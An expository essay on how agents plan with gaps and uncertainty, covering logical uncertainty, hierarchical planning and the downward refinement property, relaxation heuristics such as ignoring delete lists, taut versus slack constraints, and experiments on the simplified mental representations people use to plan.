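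To see why this produces sensible probabilities, suppose the market priced a share in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one far-off digit of π after another. If about a tenth of the digits turned out to be 7s, and no quick calculation could pick them out beforehand, a trader could sell a share in every such statement, collecting 30 cents each time and paying out 10 cents on average. Her profits would keep growing unless the market brought its price down towards 10 cents, as it must to avoid being exploited. Its prices can therefore reflect the right frequency long before anyone calculates the digits.

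Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, but their program is far too slow to be practical. Their guarantees also concern the long run, so the probability the program assigns to a given statement on a given day might still be poor. Even so, their result shows that uncertainty about what one's own knowledge implies can follow rules and need not be a failure of logic.

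The traveller with the train timetable on his desk is in this position until he checks it. If the first train has been early enough for nine in ten of the similar flights he has taken, he can reasonably put the chance that it will be early enough this time at 90%. He should be less confident if the flight leaves unusually early. When something important depends on the answer and he could find it in the timetable in a minute, he has little reason to rely on the estimate.

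### Predicting the outcome without the moves

A forecaster can also be confident about a result while knowing almost nothing about the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Garry Kasparov, long the world's top chess player, facing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to predict either player's moves. If he tried, he would guess the best move he could see, whichever of them was playing, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

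Yudkowsky also gives an everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't tell whether she will turn left, right or go straight on, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He bases this prediction on where she is trying to go and how well she knows the city.

Chess ratings, which come entirely from the results of earlier games, predict how well a player will score against an opponent without any analysis of moves. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 400-point advantage gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game.

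An agent that leaves a gap in its plan makes a similar prediction about itself. It expects its later self to solve a problem, but it can't yet say how. Yudkowsky's argument shows that this prediction is coherent. Whether the agent should believe it depends on what the agent knows about its later self and the problem it will face.

The prediction about Kasparov is based on his record at chess, and it would not carry over to Hex. Similarly, a woman who has found her way to her hotel from dozens of unfamiliar stations has good evidence that she will manage it in the next city, so she can book the room without looking at a map. That record gives her hardly any reason to think she can sort out a visa problem at the border, even if she feels equally resourceful in both situations.

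The starting position matters too. Kasparov's rating would be a poor guide to the result of a game that he began without his queen, and no player, however skilled, can win from a position where every line of play loses. Someone who trusts herself to "think of something" should therefore ask whether she will still have options by then. If she lands after the last bus and the taxis have stopped running, she may have to walk, however good she is at finding routes.

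Her later self will also need time and information. Yudkowsky's friend can read the road signs as she drives, and she can usually correct a wrong turn. The hotel guest can do the same on foot, and she has the whole evening. Lucie, with her hundred buttons and one bomb, will know no more when she has to choose than she does now, and she won't be able to correct a mistake. Her chance is one in a hundred, however many problems she has solved before.

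## When an abstract plan guarantees a concrete one

An agent that expects to "think of something" later may be wrong. In some problems, though, the abstract steps are structured so that every plan that works at the abstract level has a concrete version, and the agent can therefore settle on an abstract plan before filling in the gaps. AI planning researchers have looked for conditions that provide this guarantee, and have studied how much a planner must search without it.

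### Planning with some conditions ignored

*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) presented ABSTRIPS, a modification of an earlier planner called STRIPS. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true before the agent can do it) and its effects (what it makes true or false). ABSTRIPS ranks the preconditions by importance and first finds a plan that satisfies the most important ones, ignoring the rest. It then restores the next most important ones and inserts actions to satisfy them, repeating this step until it has restored them all.

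Bacchus and Yang illustrate the method in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* with a robot that moves between rooms. The door between Room 1 and Room 2 starts closed, and the robot must get from Room 1 to Room 2 and leave the door closed. If the planner ignores whether doors are open, its plan has a single action, which is to go through. To make the plan concrete, the planner restores the ignored condition and adds an action on each side of that one, so that the robot opens the door before going through and closes it afterwards.

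This helps only if the planner ignores the right conditions. ABSTRIPS takes a rough ranking of conditions from its user and tests each one. It assumes that everything ranked higher already holds, and looks for a short plan that would make the condition true. If it finds one, it treats the condition as a detail to plan later. For example, the planner can leave a closed door for later because the robot can open it in one action. The holiday traveller makes the same sort of judgement when he puts off planning the trip to the airport.

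However, ABSTRIPS tests the conditions one at a time. Craig Knoblock reconstructed the program in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* and found that its method assumes the details are independent, and that the method can make the planner perform worse when they are not. A robot might have a short plan for opening a door and another for picking up a box, but be unable to open the door while its arms are full. As with the flights and the hotel, it may be impossible to achieve the subgoals together even though each is achievable separately.

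### A plan can stay intact and still be impossible to finish

*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) gives the example of an architect who plans the layout of a house first, then the framing, and then where the fixtures and outlets go. This order is useful only if placing the outlets doesn't force the architect to change the layout. Knoblock wants a hierarchy of abstraction levels to have a property he calls *ordered monotonicity*, which means that no refinement of any abstract plan changes what that plan established at the abstract level.

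His program ALPINE builds hierarchies with this property from the definitions of the actions alone. In the simplest version, it follows two rules:

1. All the effects of an action belong to the same level.
2. The preconditions of an action belong to that level or a lower one.

Any actions that the planner later inserts to handle a detail can then affect only conditions at the level of that detail or below. ALPINE can also tailor the hierarchy to a particular problem. If a robot has to move boxes and can open doors as needed, the doors are a detail. If its goal is to shut a certain door, the doors may not be a detail, because the robot might have to plan a route to get there. In Knoblock's tests, ALPINE took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds to build a hierarchy for a problem.

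Ordered monotonicity keeps later steps from undoing the abstract plan, but it does not ensure that the planner can fill in the missing steps. That requires the *downward refinement property*, which Bacchus and Yang analysed in *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991). A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a problem is solvable, every abstract plan that solves it can be turned into a concrete plan. The planner then never has to backtrack to a higher level to replace an abstract plan it had chosen.

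A small example shows the difference between the two properties. Two doors connect Room 1 to Room 2. The green door is closed but opens normally, and the red door is stuck. The robot's goal is to reach Room 2, and its planner ignores whether doors are open.

- At the abstract level there are two plans, "go through the green door" and "go through the red door".
- Opening a door never changes which room the robot is in. No refinement can therefore undo what the abstract plan established about the robot's location, so ordered monotonicity holds.
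- "Go through the red door" has no refinement, because nothing the robot can do will open that door. The problem is solvable through the green door, so the downward refinement property fails.

The red-door plan trivially satisfies ordered monotonicity because it has no refinements that could violate it. Knoblock calls the property a heuristic and acknowledges that a planner may still have to backtrack when no refinement exists.

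Bacchus and Yang devised a test for the downward refinement property. For every pair of high-level actions that could follow one another in a plan and leave a gap at the next level down, the test requires a short sequence of lower-level actions that fills the gap without changing anything at the higher levels. They proved that the property holds if every pair passes, so a planner can check pairs of neighbouring steps instead of every possible plan.

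In the robot's building, one pair of actions that fails the test is going to Room 2 through the green door and then back to Room 1 through the red one. The second action requires the red door to be open, and nothing the robot can do in between will open it. The test can also fail when the property holds, because Bacchus and Yang limit the length of the sequences so that the test finishes quickly, and a gap may need a slightly longer sequence.

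### From exponential to linear

A planner that never has to backtrack between levels can search much less. Knoblock (1991) showed in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* that, under ideal conditions, abstraction reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at every point and needs a plan of 16 actions. A planner that goes through the sequences one by one may have to examine 10¹⁶ of them. Suppose instead that the planner has a hierarchy in which each refinement doubles the length of the plan, from 1 step to 2, then 4, 8 and 16. Each step leaves a gap that takes two actions to fill, and there are 10² = 100 possible pairs of actions. The planner fills 1 gap, then 2, then 4, then 8, for a total of 15, so it examines at most 1,500 pairs.

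In general, let b be the number of actions available at each point, k the number of actions needed to fill a gap, and n the number of refinements. The finished plan has length ℓ = kⁿ, and the total work is at most

bᵏ × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) = bᵏ × (ℓ − 1)/(k − 1)

Because b and k are fixed, the work grows in proportion to ℓ. A plan of 32 actions requires at most 3,100 pairs, about twice as many as before, whereas the number of complete sequences rises from 10¹⁶ to 10³².

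This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The planner can add levels as plans get longer, so the gaps stay short.
- The gaps are all about the same length.
- The planner can fill each gap without affecting the others.
- Every abstract plan can be refined, so the planner never backtracks between levels.

Knoblock's *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* concedes that such assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general. The Tower of Hanoi suits them unusually well. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Bacchus and Yang point out that each disc can have its own level of abstraction. An extra disc adds only one level, although it roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

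In other problems, the number of levels is roughly fixed, so the gaps get longer as the plan does. With only two refinements, a plan of 16 actions has an abstract version with four steps, and each gap takes four actions to fill. The planner fills five gaps (one to find the abstract plan and four to refine it) and examines up to 5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 sequences. That is still far fewer than 10¹⁶, but the number of sequences to examine for each gap now grows exponentially with the square root of the plan's length.

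Interactions between gaps also make the search longer. If the planner can fill two gaps of two actions each separately, it needs 2 × 100 = 200 attempts. If it has to fill them together, it must find four actions at once, which may take 10,000 attempts.

### When some abstract plans cannot be refined

Bacchus and Yang noticed that abstraction did not always save as much work as these calculations predicted. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a later planner called AbTweak, abstraction helped only when most abstract plans could be refined, and otherwise it sometimes made planning slower. They therefore gave each abstract plan a probability p that it could be refined to the next level. The downward refinement property is the case where p = 1.

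In the simplest case, the planner has one abstract level and tries abstract plans until it finds one that it can refine. Let E be the expected number it tries, and suppose that whether one is refinable is independent of the others. The planner always tries at least one. With probability 1 − p that plan fails, and the planner is back where it started, with an expected E still to go. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

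If one abstract plan in four is refinable, the planner tries four on average. This is often practical. Suppose abstraction only splits the 16-action problem into two halves of eight actions, so that filling in each abstract plan takes 2 × 10⁸ attempts. Searching without abstraction takes up to 10¹⁶. If abstract plans are easy to find, the planner does less work with abstraction even if only one plan in a million is refinable. Bacchus and Yang conclude that the most important thing an abstraction can do is break a problem into smaller, independent parts.

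With several levels, a planner may refine a plan successfully at one or more levels and then fail at a lower one. Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, represent the possibilities as a tree in which every plan above the concrete level has B possible refinements at the next level down. When the planner can refine a plan, it can also refine, on average, a fraction p of that plan's B refinements. They found that abstraction speeds up search considerably when p is very high or very low, but not necessarily when it is in between.

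When p is high, the planner seldom settles on an abstract plan that fails. When p is below 1/B, most abstract plans fail, but after little work, because each has on average fewer than one refinement that survives. When p is between 1/B and 1, according to their analysis, many doomed plans survive long enough for the planner to waste a lot of effort on them. The planner then does about (pB)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much work as in the ideal case. With ten refinements per plan (B = 10), four levels (n = 4) and p = ½, that is 5³ = 125 times as much.

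Abstract plans usually have many possible refinements, so p must be very small to fall in the favourable low range. If B is 50, p must be below 2%, and Bacchus and Yang report that even poor hierarchies rarely have a probability that low.

If failures are independent, as the model assumes, the calculation overstates the effort wasted at middle values of p. It gives a doomed plan the usual probability p of surviving its first refinement. But if p = ½ and a surviving plan has ten refinements, a plan that gets past the first level will almost certainly lead to a concrete plan. Only about one doomed plan in a thousand gets that far, so the planner discovers nearly all of them immediately. The wasted effort would be greatest near p = 1/B and quite small at ½.

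In real problems, however, failures often have a common cause. In one set of experiments, Bacchus and Yang used a robot that moves boxes between rooms, either by attaching and pulling them or by loading and carrying them. There are two doors between each pair of adjacent rooms, and some of them cannot be opened. With ALPINE's hierarchy, the planner chooses the rooms first, then plans the attaching and loading, and only then considers whether the doors are open. It may therefore work out how to move a box along a route before it finds that a door on the route is stuck. Trying another way of moving the box doesn't help, because the stuck door blocks every plan that uses it.

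Bacchus and Yang's program, Highpoint, starts from ALPINE's hierarchy and estimates p for different orderings by choosing random pairs of actions and checking how often a planner can fill the gap between them within a time limit. Other systems learn such estimates from experience. In the box problem, Highpoint moves the doors up to just below the choice of rooms, so the planner checks them before it considers attaching or loading anything. If every door can be opened, Highpoint keeps ALPINE's order, and the estimation only adds time. In their tests, planning with Highpoint's hierarchies was significantly faster overall.

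Abstraction makes planning exponentially slower on some problems, and on others it forces the planner to produce an exponentially longer plan than it would have found without it. So an agent can't assume that planning abstractly first is harmless.

### Reachable sets

The red-door plan looked like a solution because its description was false. When the planner ignores the doors, "go through the red door" appears to put the robot in Room 2 whether or not the door opens. If the planner had described the step correctly, the plan wouldn't have qualified as a solution at the abstract level, and the planner wouldn't have had to backtrack from it.

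In *Life*, a lecture on how agents cope with long stretches of time, Stuart Russell estimates that a hundred-year human life involves about 20 trillion muscle actions, and that a trip to one academic conference takes about three billion. Nobody can plan at that level of detail, so people must be able to commit to abstract plans. Russell calls the downward refinement property the "Holy Grail" of this kind of planning, and cites Bacchus and Yang's view that expecting it to hold in general is naïve. But he, Bhaskara Marthi and Jason Wolfe proved in 2007 that the property always holds if the descriptions of the high-level actions are true.

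Their descriptions are based on the *reachable set* of an abstract step, which is the set of all states the agent could bring about by carrying out the step in some way. Suppose the holiday traveller plans to get to a station and then take the airport train. He can get to North Station (state a) or South Station (state b), but the airport train leaves only from South Station.

1. From home, the reachable set of "get to a station" is {a, b}.
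2. From a, "take the airport train" reaches nothing, because no airport train stops there.
3. From b, it reaches the airport.
4. The reachable set of the whole plan combines what he can reach from a with what he can reach from b, so it contains the airport.

The plan works because he can choose the station he needs, even though one way of carrying out the first step would leave him stranded. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe call this *angelic* semantics because the uncertainty about how the agent will carry out a step is resolved in the agent's favour. If a friend who knew nothing about the trains were choosing where to drop him, the plan would be safe only if it worked from both stations. He was in that position when the airline chose between the 21st and 22nd of December.

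Exact reachable sets can be too complicated to write down, so the planner works with two approximations. An inner bound includes only states that the agent can definitely reach, though it may leave some out. An outer bound includes every state the agent can reach, and possibly some that it can't. Comparing the bounds for a whole plan with the goal gives one of three verdicts:

| | What it means | What the planner does |
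|---|---|---|
| The inner bound contains a goal state | The plan definitely has a concrete version | Commits to the plan |
| The outer bound contains no goal state | The plan has no concrete version | Discards the plan |
| The outer bound contains a goal state, but the inner bound doesn't | The plan may or may not have one | Refines the plan further |

Suppose the traveller can certainly walk to North Station, but would need a bus to reach South Station in time and has not checked whether there is one. For the step "get to a station", the inner bound is {a} and the outer bound is {a, b}. The airport is therefore in the outer bound for the whole plan but not in the inner one, so he has to refine the first step by looking at the bus timetable. If there is a suitable bus, b joins the inner bound and he can commit; otherwise, b drops out of the outer bound and he should discard the plan. If he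 had known from the start that no airport trains were running that day, he could have discarded the plan without looking up any buses.

Once the planner commits, it can work backwards, choosing a goal state from the inner bound, then an earlier state from which the last step is sure to reach that goal state, and so on back to the start. This gives every abstract step its own starting state and goal, so the planner can refine each one as a separate, smaller problem. For the traveller, "get to a station" becomes "get to South Station".

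Russell's example is a warehouse in which a gripper rearranges stacked blocks. The gripper can't pass through blocks and can turn around only in the top row. An exact description of "move to this square" would depend on the position of every block that might be in the way. The outer bound simply allows the gripper to reach the square. The inner bound guarantees this only if the square is free and the whole top row is clear. That condition is easy to check but excludes many moves that would succeed. On one instance with a 90-step plan, neither an ordinary planner nor a hierarchical planner without such descriptions finished within 10,000 seconds.

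How much the planner gains depends on how tight the bounds are. An empty inner bound and an outer bound that includes everything are both correct, but with them the planner can never commit to an abstract plan or discard one, so it has to refine them all. Russell identifies the remaining problem as how to write true descriptions of the effects of high-level actions, but those descriptions also have to be informative.

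### When the choice of refinement doesn't matter

Angelic semantics guarantees that at least one combination of refinements works. The traveller still has to pick the right station, because some ways of refining "get to a station" won't let him catch the train. Bita Banihashemi, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance (2017) studied a stronger condition in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world.

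Sound abstraction relates two theories, one of high-level actions and one of low-level actions. A mapping translates each high-level fact into a low-level condition and each high-level action into a low-level program, which may allow several ways of carrying out the action. The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* if every situation the low-level theory allows has a match in the high-level theory. To match, two situations must agree on the facts and on which high-level actions are possible, and they must still agree after the agent carries out any of those actions in any way the mapping allows.

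They proved that if an abstraction is sound and its high-level theory implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves the goal, then the sequence has a low-level refinement that also achieves the goal. The agent can find this refinement one step at a time. However it carries out the first action, it will be able to carry out the second, and so on to the end, so it never has to backtrack.

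"Get to a station" can't be a single action in a sound abstraction of the traveller's problem, because he can catch the airport train at only one of the two stations. He would need two actions, "get to North Station" and "get to South Station". He could then choose freely between walking to South Station and taking the bus, as long as both got him there in time for the train. The new plan is less abstract, but he can put off each remaining choice until he reaches it.

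### Planning without a guarantee

Robots that move real objects seldom have a model this tidy. A robot putting away groceries has to decide which item to move first and how to position its arm. Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez (2011) use a hierarchy to guide the high-level decisions and make the low-level ones more or less arbitrarily. They rely on the robot's ability to undo its actions instead of proving in advance that every abstract plan can be refined. For example, if the robot puts a jar where it later needs to put a box, it can move the jar.

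This is because if the robot could have reached the goal from where it started, and can undo everything it has done since, it can still reach the goal, if necessary by returning to the start and setting out again. A bad choice wastes time and effort but never makes the goal unreachable. Similarly, the traveller who goes to North Station by mistake can still go on to South Station.

But an agent can't undo the passing of time, so one with a deadline can reach a dead end even when it can reverse every physical action. If the detour takes forty minutes, the traveller reaches South Station after the train has left. Other steps are irreversible in themselves, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket or dropping a glass jar. An agent that relies on reversibility needs better evidence before taking an irreversible step than before taking a reversible one.

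Some robot planners instead correct the abstract model as they go. If the program that plans the arm's movements can't find a path to a jar because a cup is in the way, the planner adds to the abstract model that the cup blocks the jar. It then looks for a new abstract plan, which might begin by moving the cup. The first abstract plan is not guaranteed to work, but what the planner learns from its failure helps it avoid the same mistake in the next one.

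One objection to all the guarantees in this area is that they concern the planner's model, not the world. If the red door is stuck but opens in the model, Bacchus and Yang's test may pass and the inner bound may include Room 2, but the robot won't get through the door. Russell's theorem explicitly assumes that the descriptions are true. His basic version also leaves out chance and facts that the agent can't observe, and he lists both among the extensions that most real problems would need.

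The objection is correct, but such a proof can still be useful. It lets the agent rely on a few descriptions that it uses in many plans, instead of judging afresh for each plan whether it will find a way to fill the gaps. Because the agent reuses these descriptions, it has more opportunities to find out if one of them is wrong. For example, a traveller who believes there are always taxis outside the station may have tested this on fifty earlier trips, but perhaps not under unusual conditions, such as on Christmas Eve.

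## Judging difficulty by leaving constraints out

A planner that cannot prove its abstract plan has a concrete version may still estimate how hard the missing steps will be. One method is to solve an easier version of the problem, called a *relaxation*, that leaves out some of the constraints. ABSTRIPS solved a relaxation when it planned the robot's route as if every door were open.

Wentworth's essay *What's General-Purpose Search* gives the example of a maze. If one ignores the walls, the shortest path from the start to the exit is a straight line, which can be found without search. Someone exploring the maze can use the straight-line distance as a guide and first try the passages that lead towards the exit. This can mislead them badly, since they might be 5 metres from the exit but behind a wall, with the only route 40 metres long and initially leading away.

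The straight line is never longer than the real route, however, so she can use it to show that something is impossible. Suppose she walks one metre per second. If the exit closes in four seconds, she can't get out in time, and she can work this out without knowing where any of the walls are. If it closes in ten seconds, she won't make it in this maze, but she can't work that out from the straight line alone.

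### Ignoring what actions undo

Many planning problems have no distances to measure, so planning programs need something else to leave out. A common choice is the *delete relaxation*. Haslum (2006), in *Admissible Heuristics for Automated Planning*, divides the effects of a STRIPS action a into add(a), the facts it makes true, and del(a), the facts it makes false. If w is the current state, meaning the set of facts that are true, doing a leads to the state

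(w − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The delete relaxation ignores del(a), so the new state is simply w ∪ add(a). Whatever was true stays true, and facts only accumulate.

For example, suppose a woman at home needs to collect a parcel from a shop and bring it back. She has three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shop | At home | At the shop | At home |
| Collect the parcel | At the shop | Has the parcel | Nothing |
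| Go home | At the shop | At home | At the shop |

Her goal is to be at home and have the parcel. The shortest real plan uses all three actions. In the relaxed problem, the facts build up as follows:

1. At the start: {at home}
2. After going to the shop: {at home, at the shop}
3. After collecting the parcel: {at home, at the shop, has the parcel}

The relaxed plan reaches the goal in two actions because she still counts as being at home after she leaves. The estimate is therefore 2, while the real plan takes 3 actions because it includes the journey back.

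A relaxed plan can also start with the wrong step. *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014) gives a small task that takes five actions, although the shortest relaxed plan has only four because it omits moving something back. An agent that starts with that plan's first action will need six actions.

A program can check whether a relaxed plan exists by applying every action whose preconditions hold, adding all the results to the state, and repeating until the goal appears or no new facts are added. Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum and Mansinghka (2022), in *Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning*, describe this as over-approximating the states the agent can reach. In the parcel example, the goal appears after two rounds. The process soon stops because there are finitely many facts and none disappears. Finding the *shortest* relaxed plan is much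 harder. According to *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), Bylander proved in 1994 that finding one is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Programs therefore usually use a relaxed plan that may be longer than necessary. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner that worked this way and outperformed every other fully automatic system at a planning competition in 2000. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) reports that four years later, 12 of the 13 competing planners that did not have to find optimal plans used estimates from relaxed plans.

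### Why the inference runs only one way

Every plan that solves the original problem also solves the relaxed version. To see why, suppose an agent carries out such a plan in both versions. Let wᵢ be the set of facts that are true after i actions in the original, and rᵢ the corresponding set in the relaxed version.

1. Both versions start with the same facts, so w₀ = r₀.
2. Suppose that rᵢ contains everything in wᵢ. The agent can do the next action in the original, so the preconditions are in wᵢ. They are then also in rᵢ, so it can do the action in the relaxed version too.
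3. The action adds the same facts in both versions, and the relaxed version loses none. So rᵢ₊₁ contains everything in wᵢ₊₁.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 to the end of the plan shows that the final relaxed state contains everything in the final real state, including the goal.

So if there is no relaxed plan, there is no real plan either, as *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) points out. The shortest relaxed plan is also never longer than the shortest real one. The argument assumes that preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. If an action required a fact to be false, step 2 could fail, because the relaxed version might never make that fact false.

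Relaxing a planning problem means leaving out some of its constraints. This can't rule out a plan that works, because a plan that satisfies all the constraints also satisfies any subset of them.

It can, however, allow plans that don't work. Suppose the woman has to take a bus each way but has only one ticket, good for one journey. The relaxed plan still has two actions, but she has no real plan, because once she gets to the shop she can't get home. In the relaxed version, an agent can spend the same ticket or money twice, so the traveller with $1,000 could buy both the $800 flights and the $400 hotel room. In a business example from *SAP Speaks PDDL*, archiving a customer's quote rules out the other steps in processing it, but a relaxed plan can archive the quote first and then do the other steps.

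Planners can also leave out chance by letting the agent choose how each uncertain action turns out. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) notes the same asymmetry for this relaxation. If an agent can't reach the goal even when it picks the outcomes, it can't reach the goal without that choice. But an agent that can reach the goal in the relaxed problem may not be able to guarantee it in the original. The traveller whose airline will put him on a flight on either the 21st or the 22nd can be sure of dinner on the 21st only in the relaxed problem, where he picks the day.

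A relaxed solution does not by itself prove that a real one exists, but it can be informative when combined with other knowledge about the problem. Hoffmann studied 30 families of benchmark problems, including all those from the first four international planning competitions. He proved that in 24 of them, a relaxed plan exists from a state only if the goal can be reached from that state, so finding a relaxed plan guarantees that a real one exists. Establishing this required a separate proof for each family. Competition problems are also not a random sample of the problems that people or machines face.

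### Taut and slack constraints

Relaxation can also help a planner decide what to think about first. In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, Wentworth describes booking his flight as solving a relaxed version of the whole trip-planning problem, in which he considers little besides the date, the time and the cost. He then keeps the flight fixed while he works out when to set his alarm, what to eat and how to get to the airport.

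This works only if the constraints he leaves out are slack rather than taut, so that he can satisfy them later with small adjustments and keep the flight. In Bacchus and Yang's terms, the probability p that an abstract plan can be refined stays close to 1 when he leaves out a slack constraint and drops when he leaves out a taut one.

The traveller who turns up on 22 December without a ticket has left out a taut constraint. He may have arranged time off, bought presents and packed, but none of this helps him get a seat, and all of it is useless without one. Wentworth expects someone in this position to have to redo much of the plan, spend a lot or fail altogether. In October he could have chosen among many flights and arranged everything else around one of them. How taut a constraint is therefore depends partly on when the planner considers it.

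This traveller and the one who has booked a flight but not thought about how to get to the airport have both solved a relaxed problem, and neither solution shows that the rest is possible. But the second traveller knows more about the part left out, having reached the airport in several ways before, while the first has no comparable reason to expect a last-minute seat at Christmas.

Knowing several ways to reach a subgoal also makes it safer to leave for later, because if earlier decisions rule some out, others may remain. A 6 a.m. flight might rule out the train but leave the taxi. If the train were the traveller's only option, he would have to check the timetable before choosing a flight. A reader of the essay added that the choice doesn't matter to the rest of the plan, since every option ends with the traveller at the airport. This is nearly right, but if he drives, he has to pay for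 parking until he returns. Having several options also helps less if one event could stop them all, such as a snowstorm that closes both the railway and the road.

Wentworth thinks it is especially useful to know which classes of constraint are taut or slack. Someone starting a business with a reasonable budget can usually assume they can buy anything a supermarket or hardware store sells. But Wentworth expects the business to fail if the founder assumes that customers will be easy to find, or that employees with different specialisms will readily share what they know. He says his evidence that coordination is so often the hard part is qualitative.

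### Sorting constraints in an unfamiliar field

Someone new to a field may not know which constraints are taut. Wentworth imagines wanting to put an object into orbit without a big rocket, while knowing nothing about how to do it. He starts with four crude ideas:

- Lift the object to the edge of space with a weather balloon, then use a small rocket.
- Fire it from a very big gun.
- Build a tower that reaches space and throw it off the top.
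- Spin it very fast on a long tether and let go.

With either the balloon or the tower, the object gets to space and then falls back down. The general constraint is that an object must also move sideways extremely fast to stay in orbit. Wentworth's figure of about 32 times the speed of sound is too high, since a low orbit requires about 7.8 kilometres per second, or 23 times the speed of sound at sea level.

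The mistake doesn't change which constraint is harder. Lifting a kilogram 100 km takes about 1 megajoule, whereas accelerating it to 7.8 km/s takes about 30, so speed is a tauter constraint than height. Wentworth would now ignore height and air resistance, assuming he could add a 100 km tower at the end, and look for efficient ways to reach the required speed.

His general procedure is a loop:

1. Try a simple solution and see where it fails.
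2. Generalise the failure into a constraint, and look for exceptions to it, which he calls "loopholes".
3. Try to build an exception into a full solution, and see where that fails.
4. Return to step 2.

A constraint is taut if it blocks many different attempts, and slack if the agent keeps finding ways around it. Mathematicians can work similarly, alternating between trying to prove a statement and trying to construct a counterexample. Reliable methods also help locate taut constraints. A traveller who can get a taxi almost anywhere should look for the parts of his trip where he can't.

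The first round of the loop can still mislead. Nobody has built a tower even 2 km high, and weather balloons burst far below 100 km, so neither way of reaching space would work as described. Small research rockets regularly reach 100 km, which supports the conclusion that height is the easier part, but a newcomer who had only imagined trying the four ideas would not have known about those rockets.

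### What people leave out when they plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which later appeared in *Nature*, tested whether people simplify problems before they plan. They call the simplified version a *construal*. In their mazes, a construal is the set of obstacles, c, that a person takes into account, so leaving out an obstacle relaxes the problem. They define its value as

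VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan the person would make if only those obstacles existed, and U(π_c) is that plan's score in the real maze, where each move subtracts 1. The last term, |c|, is the number of obstacles in the construal. An obstacle is worth including if ignoring it would get the person stuck or waste more than one move. A summary for general readers, also titled *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, gives the simpler test of whether removing the obstacle would change the best route.

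In the first experiment, participants moved a dot to a goal on an 11 by 11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The researchers analysed data from 161 people who each completed 12 mazes. Participants generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. The researchers also split the 84 obstacles into high and low groups, once by the model's predictions and once by average awareness, and the two splits were clearly related (χ² = 23.03, w = 0.52, conventionally a large effect).

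However, people might notice an obstacle just because they pass close to it, and they might misremember what they were aware of. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared when the participant started to move. Afterwards, 78 participants saw pairs of possible positions and chose the one they thought had contained an obstacle. The model predicted how accurate and how confident they were.

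Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and another 80 people followed a trail along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped to predict what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for what the control groups remembered. In two further experiments, 167 and 179 people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to see them, and they tended to uncover the ones the model included. The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors, such as distance from the route. On every measure, removing the model from the combined analysis worsened the fit by the largest or second-largest amount of any predictor.

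These results are good evidence that planning affects which details people attend to, but weaker evidence that people choose those details optimally. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of the data and ran a new experiment. They found that people were more aware of an obstacle when they were also aware of its nearest neighbours. The model fitted people's reports better in all three data sets when it was modified to average each obstacle's predicted importance with that of its neighbours. People may therefore take an irrelevant obstacle into account because it is next to a relevant one, or overlook a relevant one because its neighbours are irrelevant.

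### Choosing what to leave out

In a comment on Wentworth's 2022 essay, Leon Lang wrote that he was "not sure if 'relax the problem' is a clear instruction". He thought a person would already need some sense of how problems divide up to follow it. In his view, this exposed some hidden complexity but did not contradict the essay. Wentworth's reply addressed a different point. Lang's comment suggests a serious objection, which is that a planner can't use relaxation to find out which constraints are easy if it has to know that before it can leave them out.

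*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) raises a formal version of this problem. To measure exactly how good a simplification is, a planner has to compare its results with those from the full problem, so finding the best simplification takes more work than never simplifying. Ho and colleagues' program, for example, plans with every possible set of obstacles, which means 128 (2⁷) sets when there are seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues present the program as a standard for comparison and leave open how people find good simplifications.

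The objection doesn't affect relaxation as a source of estimates. The delete relaxation leaves out the same kind of constraint in every problem, so nobody has to judge which ones are easy. The original problem is at least as hard as the relaxed one whatever the planner leaves out, though a poor choice makes this bound less useful. If the planner drops every constraint, for instance, the bound is only that the cost is at least zero.

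To decide what to leave for later, a planner must know what is hard, but it doesn't have to learn this again for every goal. Wentworth argues that useful relaxations depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a tight calendar can start by finding a free slot whether the plan is for a workout, a meeting or a trip to the cinema. They have usually learned from experience that time is scarce.

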